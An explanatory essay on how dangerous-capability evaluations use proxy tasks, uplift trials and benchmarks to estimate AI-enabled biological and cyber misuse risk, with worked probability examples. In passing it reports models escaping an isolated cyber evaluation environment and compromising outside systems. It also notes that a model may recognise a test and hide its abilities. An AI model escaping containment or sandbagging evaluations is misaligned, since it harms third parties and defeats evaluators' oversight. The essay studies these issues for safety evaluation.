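# Proxy tests of key steps in biological and cyber misuse, and how well they predict real uplift

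## What a proxy test is and why evaluators test steps instead of attacks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause serious harm if misused. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent researchers run them too. The main concern in biology is that a model could help someone make and spread a dangerous pathogen. In cybersecurity, a model could help someone break into systems that hospitals or power companies depend on, or break in by itself. Evaluators cannot allow a real attack in order to test this, so they use proxy tasks, which require some of the same abilities and are safe to run and score. The value of this method depends on how much evaluators can infer about the harmful act from the proxy score.

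An attack chain is the ordered series of steps an attacker must complete, from planning to effect. A bottleneck step is one where most attempts would fail, or that takes the attacker the most resources. A model may help a great deal with one step, such as understanding a laboratory method, and not at all with another, such as obtaining a laboratory. In its draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that a model helps with only some tasks in such a chain, and that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk more. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By that definition, a model that does very well on a virology exam is not dangerous if attackers were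 not held back by a lack of virology knowledge.

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI model than with the tools they already had. To measure it, researchers need a control group that works without AI, usually with only the internet. For example, if 10 in 100 people in the control group complete a step and 15 in 100 complete it with a model, the uplift is five percentage points. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what exists without it. It depends on uplift, but also on how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could complete the steps where the model doesn't help, and what defences they would face. Measuring uplift at a bottleneck step is therefore not enough to estimate marginal risk.

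### What stands in for what

The easiest substitution replaces hazardous knowledge with knowledge close to it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives the example of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them). Its questions test knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that may be related to what a malicious person would want to know. Evaluators infer from a model's score whether it is likely to have the dangerous knowledge too.

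For laboratory work, evaluators use a benign proxy, which is a stand-in task whose product is harmless. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes a test in which a model helps a person make a safe biological agent that resembles a dangerous one. The safe agent can be a harmless laboratory virus. The proxy is meant to remove the danger while still requiring the same skills.

Evaluators replace an attack on a real network with either a cyber range, a simulated network where they can safely try a multi-step attack, or a capture-the-flag task (CTF), a security exercise that the player solves by finding a hidden string in a deliberately weak system. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that evaluators can usually recast even a complicated range exercise as a CTF. A computer can then grade the exercise by checking whether the player found the string.

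In its guidelines, the U.S. AI Safety Institute sorts test tasks by how closely they relate to misuse. The closest are tasks that an attacker might actually face, such as an authorised attempt to break into a working IT system. Cybersecurity has such tests because a system's owner can consent to an attack, whereas nobody can consent to an epidemic. Safe proxies of the kind just described come next, followed by single steps taken out of the chain, and then by tasks that experts believe need similar skills. The institute values evidence from this fourth group according to how similar the tasks are to the misuse, and accepts distantly similar tasks only if a large error is tolerable. The last group consists of tasks that are plainly easier than the misuse, such as finding security flaws in short snippets of code.

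A test of a single step or an easy task is a rule-out test, meaning that failure is good evidence that a model is not dangerous, but a pass shows little. A model that cannot do one necessary step is unlikely to carry someone through all of them, and a model that cannot do the easy version of a task is unlikely to do the hard one. A model that passes may still fail at the other steps or the harder version, which remain untested.

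### Why evaluators stop short of the whole attack

Evaluators use proxies partly for safety, ethical and legal reasons. If beginners in a trial succeeded in making a real pathogen, the trial would have created that pathogen and taught people how to make it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute says that realistic imitation of attackers may be "prohibitively dangerous or unethical", and the Frontier Model Forum adds that legal obstacles mean even the most realistic exercises must use proxies.

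Test material can also be a hazard, because questions that followed a real route to a weapon closely enough would work as a guide to it. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a trade-off between matching a test to a specific harm and letting outsiders check it. The closer the match, the stronger the case for keeping the whole test private. Sharing it with selected auditors helps a little.

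In cybersecurity, the model being tested can itself be the hazard. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or advanced laboratories, and that evaluators should not attempt this after such containment failures.

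Time is short as well. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, according to a post published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The post gives the personal view of someone who helped run the Active Site trial, which studied novices doing laboratory tasks with and without AI. That trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and ran for eight weeks, during which four new frontier models came out. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum estimates that developers can compare a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks within days, and can test the steps thought to be bottlenecks in a few days to a couple of weeks.

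Cost is a less clear-cut reason than the others because the two sources that give prices disagree. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a trial large enough to detect an effect costs millions. According to the METR post, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. That is more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting questions, but less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical research tasks in biology.

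Part of the gap comes from what each side counts. SecureBio stresses that running a finished benchmark on the next model costs a fraction of building it. The METR post replies, in effect, that much of a benchmark's value lay in showing that models did worse than experts, and that models now beat most benchmarks within months, so the two methods are closer in cost per useful year than they look. It also says that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. That is true while a trial is running, but not for a model that appears a month after the participants have left. Neither writer is neutral, since one is defending benchmarks and the other wants more trials, and three projects are little evidence for a general price. I would conclude only that building a good benchmark can cost as much as a trial, and that the saving comes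 from reusing it for as long as the scores still distinguish between models.

### How evaluators choose the steps

The Frontier Model Forum calls its method for choosing steps a bottleneck assessment. Specialists study past cases and current obstacles, then identify the barriers they would worry about an AI model removing. Evaluators build a test for each barrier and calibrate its difficulty against people of known skill. If the specialists think novices fail mostly because they lack wet-lab skill (skill in handling real cells, DNA and chemicals in a laboratory), evaluators test whether a model enables novices to carry out laboratory procedures. The choice of test also depends on whether the threat is that a model helps someone build a weapon or steal one.

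Developers often use expert performance as the threshold. If a novice using a model scores well below experts on the key tasks, developers conclude that the barrier remains, and one remaining necessary barrier can be enough for a finding of low risk. This assumes that people well short of expert level pose no serious threat. If a model clears every barrier on the list, developers either test it in a simulation of a longer part of the chain or apply precautionary safeguards.

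The weak point of this approach is the list of steps to test, because specialists may name the wrong barrier. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a model that fails a test of devising new threats might still help an attacker in a way nobody tested. An attacker can also combine two models that fail at different steps.

Goemans and colleagues set out the reasoning in more detail for cybersecurity. Their subject is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. They choose an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it could not do the harmful thing even with no safeguards in place. The argument runs as follows:

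1. The objective is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. Evaluators break the objective into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. They start with the easiest, on the theory that a model which cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones. The worked example is a technical non-expert who looks for and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
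3. They turn each risk model into proxy tasks, here one suite of CTFs on finding weaknesses and another on exploiting them, with score thresholds that match the skill of different attackers. "No uplift" then has an exact meaning: the model does not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above.
4. They measure performance, either by letting the model work alone or by giving it to people, and they document their elicitation, the effort made to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, time and training.

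The argument depends on its third step. The proxy tasks are adequate only if failure to reach the threshold implies that the risk model is of no concern. This requires construct validity, meaning that a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Goemans and colleagues propose to support it with expert judgement and with experiments on how people of each skill level score unaided. They also list what could undermine it. Evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model does badly at. Skills may interact in ways that separate scores miss. Volunteers in an experiment lack the motives and practical constraints of real attackers, so the human data needed to set the thresholds are also doubtful.

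Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, dispute the fourth step of the argument. They say a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound. In their best example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a security benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly, so the first figure could not have supported an argument that the model lacked this ability.

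For misuse by people, evaluators need not find everything a model can do, only more than an attacker could find. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that current practice achieves it. Goemans and colleagues would set thresholds low to leave a margin. That seems sensible against amateurs but weak against states, which may have private data and months to work. The dispute now matters less in biology, because a test that models pass can no longer rule anything out, and the METR post reports that models outperform experts on most of the field's benchmarks.

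### Comparing with what attackers already have

Once a model passes a proxy test, it is useful to compare the world with that model to the world without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies this comparison to open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It defines marginal risk as the extra risk from deliberate misuse beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, an open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information is on the internet. A benchmark score alone cannot show whether the model adds anything, because the benchmark has no control group.

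Under the framework Kapoor and colleagues propose, an analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, provides evidence of the marginal risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. The biosecurity and cybersecurity analyses both lacked an account of existing risk and any evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues say these gaps leave the studies insufficient to show an increase in risk, but do not make them wrong.

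They also applied the framework to automated searches for software weaknesses, and judged the marginal risk of open models low because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They were judging the models of early 2024, and assumed that defenders would keep the better tools. The framework can still be used, but the risk has to be reassessed for each generation of models.

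It also needs a fixed point of comparison. A new model may add a lot compared with web search alone but very little compared with last year's model. A developer who always compares with the previous release could find a small increase every time while the total kept growing.

In its draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute applies the idea to foundation models in general. It tells developers to estimate likelihood and impact for each combination of attacker and harm, relative to the tools already available. They should also consider how many potential attackers exist, what they want, what physical resources they lack and how well society can defend itself. A model adds little for a group that is already likely to succeed or one that has no hope of obtaining the materials. The effect should be largest for people who lack only what the model provides, so the same uplift at one step can mean very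 different marginal risks depending on the attacker.

### From argument to incident

SecureBio ranks the kinds of evidence about biological risk by how much they can prove. Theoretical argument, which includes expert interviews, forecasting exercises and reasoning from past weapons programmes, ranks lowest. It is cheap to produce and led people to fund all the higher-ranked kinds, but it will not convince a sceptic who doubts that skill in one field carries over to another.

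Computer-based evaluations come next, ranging from multiple-choice questions to long tasks in a simulated research environment. SecureBio compares them to the test-tube studies that precede clinical trials. These evaluations are repeatable and let evaluators compare models. Poor performance by a properly elicited model offers some reassurance, though wrongly clearing a dangerous model is a much worse error than wrongly suspecting a safe one. SecureBio does not rank demonstrations, such as a striking transcript of a single conversation, as a separate category because it regards them as a way of presenting evidence.

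Uplift studies in real laboratories are the most convincing experiments available, but a trial with too few participants, the wrong participants or too little time can miss an effect, and readers may then mistake the result for evidence that the model is safe. SecureBio considers only the Active Site trial large enough so far. It hopes to connect benchmarks to trials by identifying where participants failed, or succeeded with a model's help, and finding benchmark tasks that follow the same pattern. If scores on those tasks tracked uplift, evaluators could use them to cheaply estimate uplift for models that no trial had covered. The METR post proposes something similar, with trials perhaps twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers run on every release.

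Actual incidents and near-misses are the strongest evidence of uplift, but even they may not be conclusive. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who were already almost capable of an attack and got a little extra help, and it would be hard to prove that they would have failed without that help.

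## How a gain at one step changes the chance of the whole attack

Most proxy tests cover only one or a few steps of an attack chain, so evaluators need a model of how the steps combine to draw conclusions about the whole attack. In the simplest model, the chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances of completing each step. Suppose a chain has five steps, and an attacker without AI has chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 of completing them. The chance of completing all five is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0108, or about 1 in 93. The numbers in this and all later worked examples are illustrations, not estimates of any real attack.

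If a model doubles the attacker's chance of success at the last step, from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance of the whole attack also doubles, to 0.0216. If it instead raises the chance at the first step from 0.9 to 1, the chance of the whole attack rises by 11%, to 0.012. Both steps gain ten percentage points, but the effect on the whole attack depends on the step's risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. Since no chance can exceed 1, improving a step with chance p can multiply the chance of the whole attack by at most 1/p.

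| Step | Chance without AI | Whole chain if this step became certain | Largest possible multiple (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.012 | 1.1 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.0135 | 1.25 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.0216 | 2 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 0.036 | 3.3 |
| Fifth | 0.1 | 0.108 | 10 |

If the first two steps were planning and background reading, a model could get full marks on tests of both and raise the chance of the attack succeeding by only 39%. Even a model that made the first four steps certain would leave the attacker with a 0.1 chance of success, because the last step would be no easier.

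The limit of 1/p grows without bound as p approaches zero. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it as the main measure of uplift. When nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This is a reasonable alarm, but an infinite ratio cannot usefully be multiplied with the gains at other steps, because one success in 50 against none gives the same ratio as 40 in 50 against none.

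### Where the simple model breaks

Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the exact chance of the whole attack only if each is measured among people who have already completed the earlier steps. Evaluators usually test a step on participants who have not had to do this. The two chances differ when steps share a skill. Suppose the last two steps need the same laboratory skill, so that everyone able to do the fifth can also do the fourth. Then a third of the people who complete the fourth step go on to complete the fifth, rather than a tenth, and the chance of the whole attack is 0.036, more than three times the first estimate. In that case, a model that made the fourth step certain would not raise the chance of the whole attack, because the people it helped would still fail at the fifth.

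Steps can also partly succeed, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges that its yes-or-no steps miss this. Some preparatory steps in a cyberattack can hardly fail, but the quality of the preparation varies and affects later steps. A test that only recorded whether attackers finished the preparation would show no uplift, even if better preparation made the rest of the attack much more likely to work.

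Attackers can try more than once. Someone who gets ten independent tries at the last step has a 0.65 chance of succeeding at least once, which raises the chance of the whole attack from 0.0108 to 0.070. The fourth step is then the bottleneck, and doubling the chance per try at the last step raises the overall chance by only 37%. Real tries are not independent, because a person who lacks a skill tends to fail for the same reason each time, so retries help less than this calculation suggests unless the person learns from each failure. A model that was good at diagnosing failures could therefore help a lot, and a test that allowed only one attempt would not detect this. AI could also increase the number of attempts without making any of them better. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on modelling cyber risk, therefore counts attackers and attempts per attacker separately from the chance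 of success.

A model may also let an attacker bypass a step. According to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), an analysis of a biological AI model under EU law, new technology affects the chain mainly by making steps easier or letting attackers bypass them. If an attacker can replace the fifth step with one that has a 0.4 chance of success, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises to 0.043. A proxy test of the original fifth step would still show no uplift.

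Some steps of an attack are never tested. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) objected that access to information is only one part of the chain, and that no detailed model or evidence connected better access to a greater chance of harm. Its conclusion that the models of 2024 added little cannot be extended to current ones, but the objection about the missing connection applies whichever model is tested. The product model supplies part of that connection. If AI changes nothing at the untested steps, their chances cancel out when we compare attacks with and without AI, so doubling the combined chance of success at the tested steps doubles the chance of the whole attack. But the test cannot show whether that chance rose from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10 or from 1 in a million to 2 in a million.

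### Attackers who start with different skills

So far the attacker has been a single person with fixed chances. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a population of possible biological attackers who differ in power, roughly their ability and resources. Each actor must pass N steps, and the chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for weak actors to close to one for powerful ones. Power is distributed according to a power law, so weak actors are very common and powerful ones very rare.

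Sandberg and Nelson find that if an attack happens, a powerful actor is probably responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors the most.

As a simplified example, suppose there are 500 weak actors for every strong one, and that a strong actor has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each step and a weak one 0.3. If the attack takes seven steps, the strong actor has a 0.48 chance of completing it, while the 500 weak actors together produce 0.11 successes on average. A successful attack is therefore about four times as likely to come from the strong actor. If the attack takes three steps, the strong actor's chance rises to 0.73, but the weak actors produce 13.5 successes on average, over 18 times the strong actor's average.

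*The Case for ESM3* uses this result to argue against the view that a biological AI tool contributes to risk only if it can affect the chain by itself. It argues that a tool that makes several steps somewhat easier in effect shortens the chain. The direction of the effect seems right, but its size depends on the assumed curves and on how much easier each step actually becomes, which the model cannot determine.

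Differences between attackers also limit what we can learn from a trial with novices. Suppose 90 of 100 possible attackers are novices who each have a 0.001 chance of success, and the other 10 are trained and each have a 0.1 chance. Doubling the novices' chances raises the expected number of successful attacks by 8%, while doubling the trained attackers' chances raises it by 92%. If a trial found a twofold gain among novices, we still would not know whether trained people gained as much.

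### How errors multiply

Suppose evaluators have estimated the risk ratio at each of the five steps to within a factor of 2, so the true ratio could be anywhere from half to double the estimate. Multiplying the ratios also multiplies their errors. If the errors are independent, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and the uncertainty in the product is a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. If the errors are perfectly correlated, none cancel, and the factor is 2⁵ = 32. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, it is about 15.

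If the ratio is 1.4 at every step, about what the Active Site trial estimated for laboratory work, the product is 5.4. If the errors are independent, the true figure could lie between 1.1 and 25, so the model helps, but by an unknown amount. If the errors are correlated, the range widens to 0.17 to 172, and evaluators could not tell whether the model helps or hinders.

It is optimistic to assume that the errors at different steps are independent, because they are probably correlated. If evaluators fail to draw out a model's full ability at one step, they probably fail at the others too. If volunteers give up sooner than a determined attacker would, this affects every step they attempt.

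A factor of 2 may be optimistic too, particularly for the bottleneck step that matters most. Trials are least precise there because few people succeed. Suppose a trial has 50 people in each group, and successes at a hard step rise from 5 to 10. The estimated ratio is 2, but the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.4. If successes at an easy step rise from 40 to 45 in a trial of the same size, the interval stays within about 18% of the estimated ratio.

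Evaluators can avoid some of this by testing a longer part of the chain in one exercise, which gives one ratio with one error. This also captures skills that steps share and failures that carry over from one step to the next. Where they can't do this, they have to use judgement to estimate what the tests don't cover. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for example, combines past cases with expert estimates.

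### Why failing a test is more informative than passing it

Rule-out tests are better at establishing that a model is not dangerous than that it is. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) shows that this remains true of harder tests. A model that knows obscure biology may be unable to correct a failed experiment, and one that can correct an expert's experiment may still be no use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask.

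The size of this asymmetry depends on how many harmless models pass. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Their test passes every dangerous model and 60% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 such models, all 100 dangerous ones and 540 of the 900 harmless ones would pass. A pass raises the probability of danger from 10% to 100 in 640, or 15.6%. The 360 models that fail are all harmless, so a fail lowers the probability to zero.

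Passing three tests of this kind would raise the probability that a model is dangerous to only 34% if the tests were independent, and to less if they all mostly measured general ability. As models improve, the share of harmless ones that pass approaches 100%. Once they all pass, the test is saturated. A pass then leaves the probability at 10%, and no model fails, so the test can no longer rule out danger.

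Righetti proposes starting from a test that would convince sceptics and working backwards. His example is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a secure laboratory and perhaps three months. Far fewer harmless models would pass a trial like this, so a pass would be stronger evidence that a model is dangerous. He also wants people to agree in advance on what result would justify costly action.

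A fail rules out danger only if every dangerous model passes. If weak elicitation makes 10% of the dangerous models fail, then 10 dangerous models fail along with the 360 harmless ones, and a model that fails has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. If 30% of dangerous models fail, the chance is 7.7%. At 40% it is 10%, the same as before the test, because dangerous models fail as often as harmless ones and the result carries no information. These figures keep the harmless pass rate at 60%. Weak elicitation would probably lower that rate too, which in the 30% case could reduce the chance of danger from 7.7% to about 5.4%.

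Whether 2.7% is low enough depends on how bad each of the two mistakes would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as holding back a harmless one, a developer should release only when the probability of danger is below about 2%. In this example, the model's failure on the test would not be enough to clear it for release.

Weak supporting software, as in the GPT-4 Turbo example, is only one way elicitation can fall short. SecureBio points out that a model may also recognise a test and hide what it can do. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* criticises developers for not testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task. When that post appeared, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and there was little evidence that it had done so.

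*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model that fails to complete a simulated network attack in ten runs may succeed with a larger computing budget. Even at the same budget, zero successes in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 31%, using the usual 95% confidence interval.

### What would validate a proxy

Medicine has a long history with the same problem. A surrogate endpoint is an easily measured result that researchers use to predict the outcome that matters, such as tumour size in place of survival. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the formal study of surrogates to criteria that the statistician Ross Prentice published in 1989. His idea was that a test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term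 Sustained Progression*, a study of whether early relapses in multiple sclerosis predict later disability, gives the criteria as four conditions:

1. The treatment improves the outcome that matters.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
4. Once researchers adjust for the surrogate, the treatment has no significant further effect on the outcome.

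In an uplift trial, the treatment is access to the AI model, the surrogate is success on the proxy task, and the outcome is completion of the harmful act. The fourth condition means that two people who pass the proxy, one with AI and one without, must be equally likely to complete the act. If the model gives people answers without the skill to use them, the condition fails and the proxy exaggerates uplift. The condition also fails if the model helps with steps that the proxy leaves out, and the proxy then understates uplift.

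This is hard to meet even in medicine, where *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard". It is harder still for AI misuse, because evaluators can directly check only the second condition. Checking the others directly would require someone to observe the harmful act, so evaluators can at best check them against a longer harmless task.

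The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, in the late 1980s, is a well-known case of a surrogate that failed. Patients who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, hoping to prevent deaths. In the trial, more patients died on two of these drugs than on a placebo.

A proxy test for AI could fail in the same way. People who answer laboratory troubleshooting questions well are probably better at laboratory work, since both abilities come from years of practice. If a model answers the questions for a novice, the novice scores higher without having practiced. The correlation among unaided people therefore does not show that uplift on the questions predicts uplift in the laboratory.

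### Why one trial is not enough

Medical statisticians responded to this difficulty by comparing many trials. Weir and Taylor describe two measures of a surrogate's value. One, at the patient level, is how well a person's surrogate result predicts that person's outcome. The other, at the trial level, is whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. NICE, the UK's health technology agency, warns in its guidance against relying on the patient-level association alone, especially if it comes from one trial. Another measure, the surrogate threshold effect, is the smallest effect on the surrogate that would justify predicting any effect on the outcome. An AI equivalent would be the smallest rise in a benchmark score that justified predicting any uplift.

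SecureBio proposes linking benchmarks to laboratory trials through "correlates of uplift". These are modelled on correlates of protection, the immune measurements that vaccine researchers use to estimate whether a vaccine will prevent disease. The main test is whether the difference in uplift between two models matches the difference in their benchmark scores. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* uses both Prentice's criteria and comparison across trials to check correlates of protection.

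Antibody levels vary from one vaccinated person to the next, so a single vaccine trial can show whether people with higher levels are better protected. A benchmark score, however, is the same for every participant who uses the AI model, so a trial of one model gives only one pair of numbers, the model's score and its measured uplift. Adding participants makes the uplift figure more precise but cannot show whether uplift rises with the score. Two models are also too few to test this, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

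With five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation of 0.5 needs about 16 models. Testing each in a separate trial would cost about $30 million, based on the Active Site trial's cost of $1.9 million, though testing several models in one trial would cost considerably less. Even with enough models, any benchmark score that rises over time will correlate with any uplift that rises over time, because newer models are better at almost everything. Comparing models of similar general ability that differ on the benchmark is more informative.

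Existing studies do not supply these data. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using language models on harmful tasks or stand-ins for them, and only five report an uplift ratio. The tasks and scoring also differ between studies. Vaccaro and colleagues still propose a regression that predicts uplift from several benchmark scores, with human trials reserved for spot checks and for models with high predicted uplift. Using more benchmarks in the regression requires first testing more models on people.

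### Predicting validity from similarity

Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest a way to judge a proxy whose target nobody can test. Experts would describe each task with 18 numbers covering the thinking, fields of knowledge and resources it requires, and features of the risk such as how easily the activity can be detected. A formula would turn two such descriptions into a similarity score. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of safe tasks to find out how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other. They would use that relationship to estimate whether a proxy is valid for a dangerous task.

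In Vaccaro and colleagues' worked example, the proxy is designing a laboratory method for a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire materials with dangerous uses. The similarity score is 0.78, which a logistic curve converts into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. They say they assumed the curve's parameters for illustration. The same parameters would give a proxy with zero similarity a 68% chance of being valid, so most of the 88% comes from the assumed parameters rather than the tasks' similarity. The similarity formula also needs repair, because doubling all of its weights halves the score when it should make no difference.

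The main text and the appendix also set different standards for a "valid" proxy. In the main text, a proxy must explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. In the appendix, a correlation of 0.25 is enough, at which the proxy would explain about 6%. A proxy that weak could help researchers choose which tasks to study next, but it would be a poor basis for judging a model safe.

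The approach is still worth trying, because it would replace an expert's impression that two tasks are alike with a prediction that researchers can check, but they can check it only on safe tasks. A real attacker has to avoid detection, obtain restricted materials and work without asking colleagues for help. If few of the safe tasks involve similar constraints, accurate predictions on them are weak evidence that the prediction for an attack is accurate.

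## Automated tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving

Most of the biology tests that AI developers report are benchmarks that a computer can run and score without human participants. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed what eight AI companies had published about biological risk. The review, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common were the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, parts of LAB-Bench, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

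Each of these benchmarks represents a different barrier. WMDP tests knowledge of the relevant science, LAB-Bench tests the use of published methods, and VCT tests the ability to work out why an experiment failed. Newer benchmarks require the model to do computer-based laboratory work itself. Cai explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that SecureBio designs each benchmark to measure one capability, so that evaluators can combine several to match a particular route to harm.

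### Textbook knowledge and published methods

The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Ho and Berg think many of them are more like science quiz questions than laboratory tasks, possibly because the benchmark was designed for research on making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. A high score shows that a model knows the subject, but textbook knowledge is the easiest kind to get without AI.

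FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for scientific research, made LAB-Bench to test whether models could be useful research assistants. Its multiple-choice questions cover reading figures, handling DNA sequences and planning cloning experiments, among other tasks. For one part, ProtocolQA, FutureHouse inserted errors into published laboratory protocols and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make. They also point out that an attacker could download the correct protocol, which would not contain the inserted errors.

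In early 2023, models mostly scored below expert level on the public biology benchmarks. By June 2025, they scored clearly above it on most of them, and Ho and Berg judged both WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated.

Whether models saturate a test can depend on its answer format. OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA so that models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, below an expert baseline of 54%. A model can apparently recognise a correct answer that it would not have produced on its own. I think the open-answer score is more relevant, because an attacker would not have a list of options to choose from.

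### How a troubleshooting question works

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built VCT to test the practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio explains that laboratory work often depends on interpreting an ambiguous result and deciding what to do next, which people learn from colleagues more than from books. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, aiming for ones whose answers are not online. The original test has 322 questions, many with images. It covers methods that could be misused, but excludes general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

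A typical question describes an experiment, how someone carried it out and a result that looks wrong. Four to ten statements follow, for example about possible causes or which steps to change. The model scores zero on the question unless it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

Guessing rarely succeeds on questions that require selecting every correct statement. Someone who picks at random has a 25% chance on an ordinary question with four options, but a 1 in 15 chance of choosing the right combination from four statements and about a 1 in 1,000 chance from ten.

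All-or-nothing scoring also turns small differences in knowledge into large differences in score. Suppose every question has five statements, and a person judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the judgements are independent, that person scores 0.74⁵, or 22%. A model that judges each statement correctly 85% of the time scores 44%, twice as high, although it is only 11 percentage points better on each statement. This scoring suits laboratory problems where one wrong change ruins the experiment better than those where finding one of several causes is enough to rescue it.

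A question of this kind leaves out most of what a novice would find difficult. Its writer has already noticed that something went wrong, picked out the relevant facts and included the right explanation in the list. A novice might not notice the problem, or might leave the crucial detail out of their question to the model. They would then have to obtain equipment and carry out the advice by hand. Cai adds that VCT covers only single exchanges, whereas someone in a laboratory could go back to the model with each new result. This probably makes the test understate how useful a model is.

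### What it means to beat 94% of experts

The best-known VCT result is for o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. When each expert was compared with o3 on the same questions, o3 outscored 94% of them.

This comparison is fairer than many because the experts answered questions in their own fields and could look things up. The result shows that a widely available model could answer written questions about practical virology better than most specialists. Developers had been treating scores well below expert level as evidence that a barrier remained, but after this result they could no longer do so for the barrier that VCT is a proxy for.

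The 94% figure is the share of experts that o3 outscored, and it does not show by how much. Some of these comparisons may also be noisy, because each expert answers only part of the test. On another SecureBio benchmark, OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. Strict scoring explains some of the low expert average, but laboratories also differ in how they do things, and experts may sometimes have disagreed with the official answer for good reason.

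The comparison also does not show that a novice with o3 could match an expert in the laboratory, since the model supplies answers but not hands-on practice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) examines how much novices gain when they use models on tests like these.

### Scores in 2026

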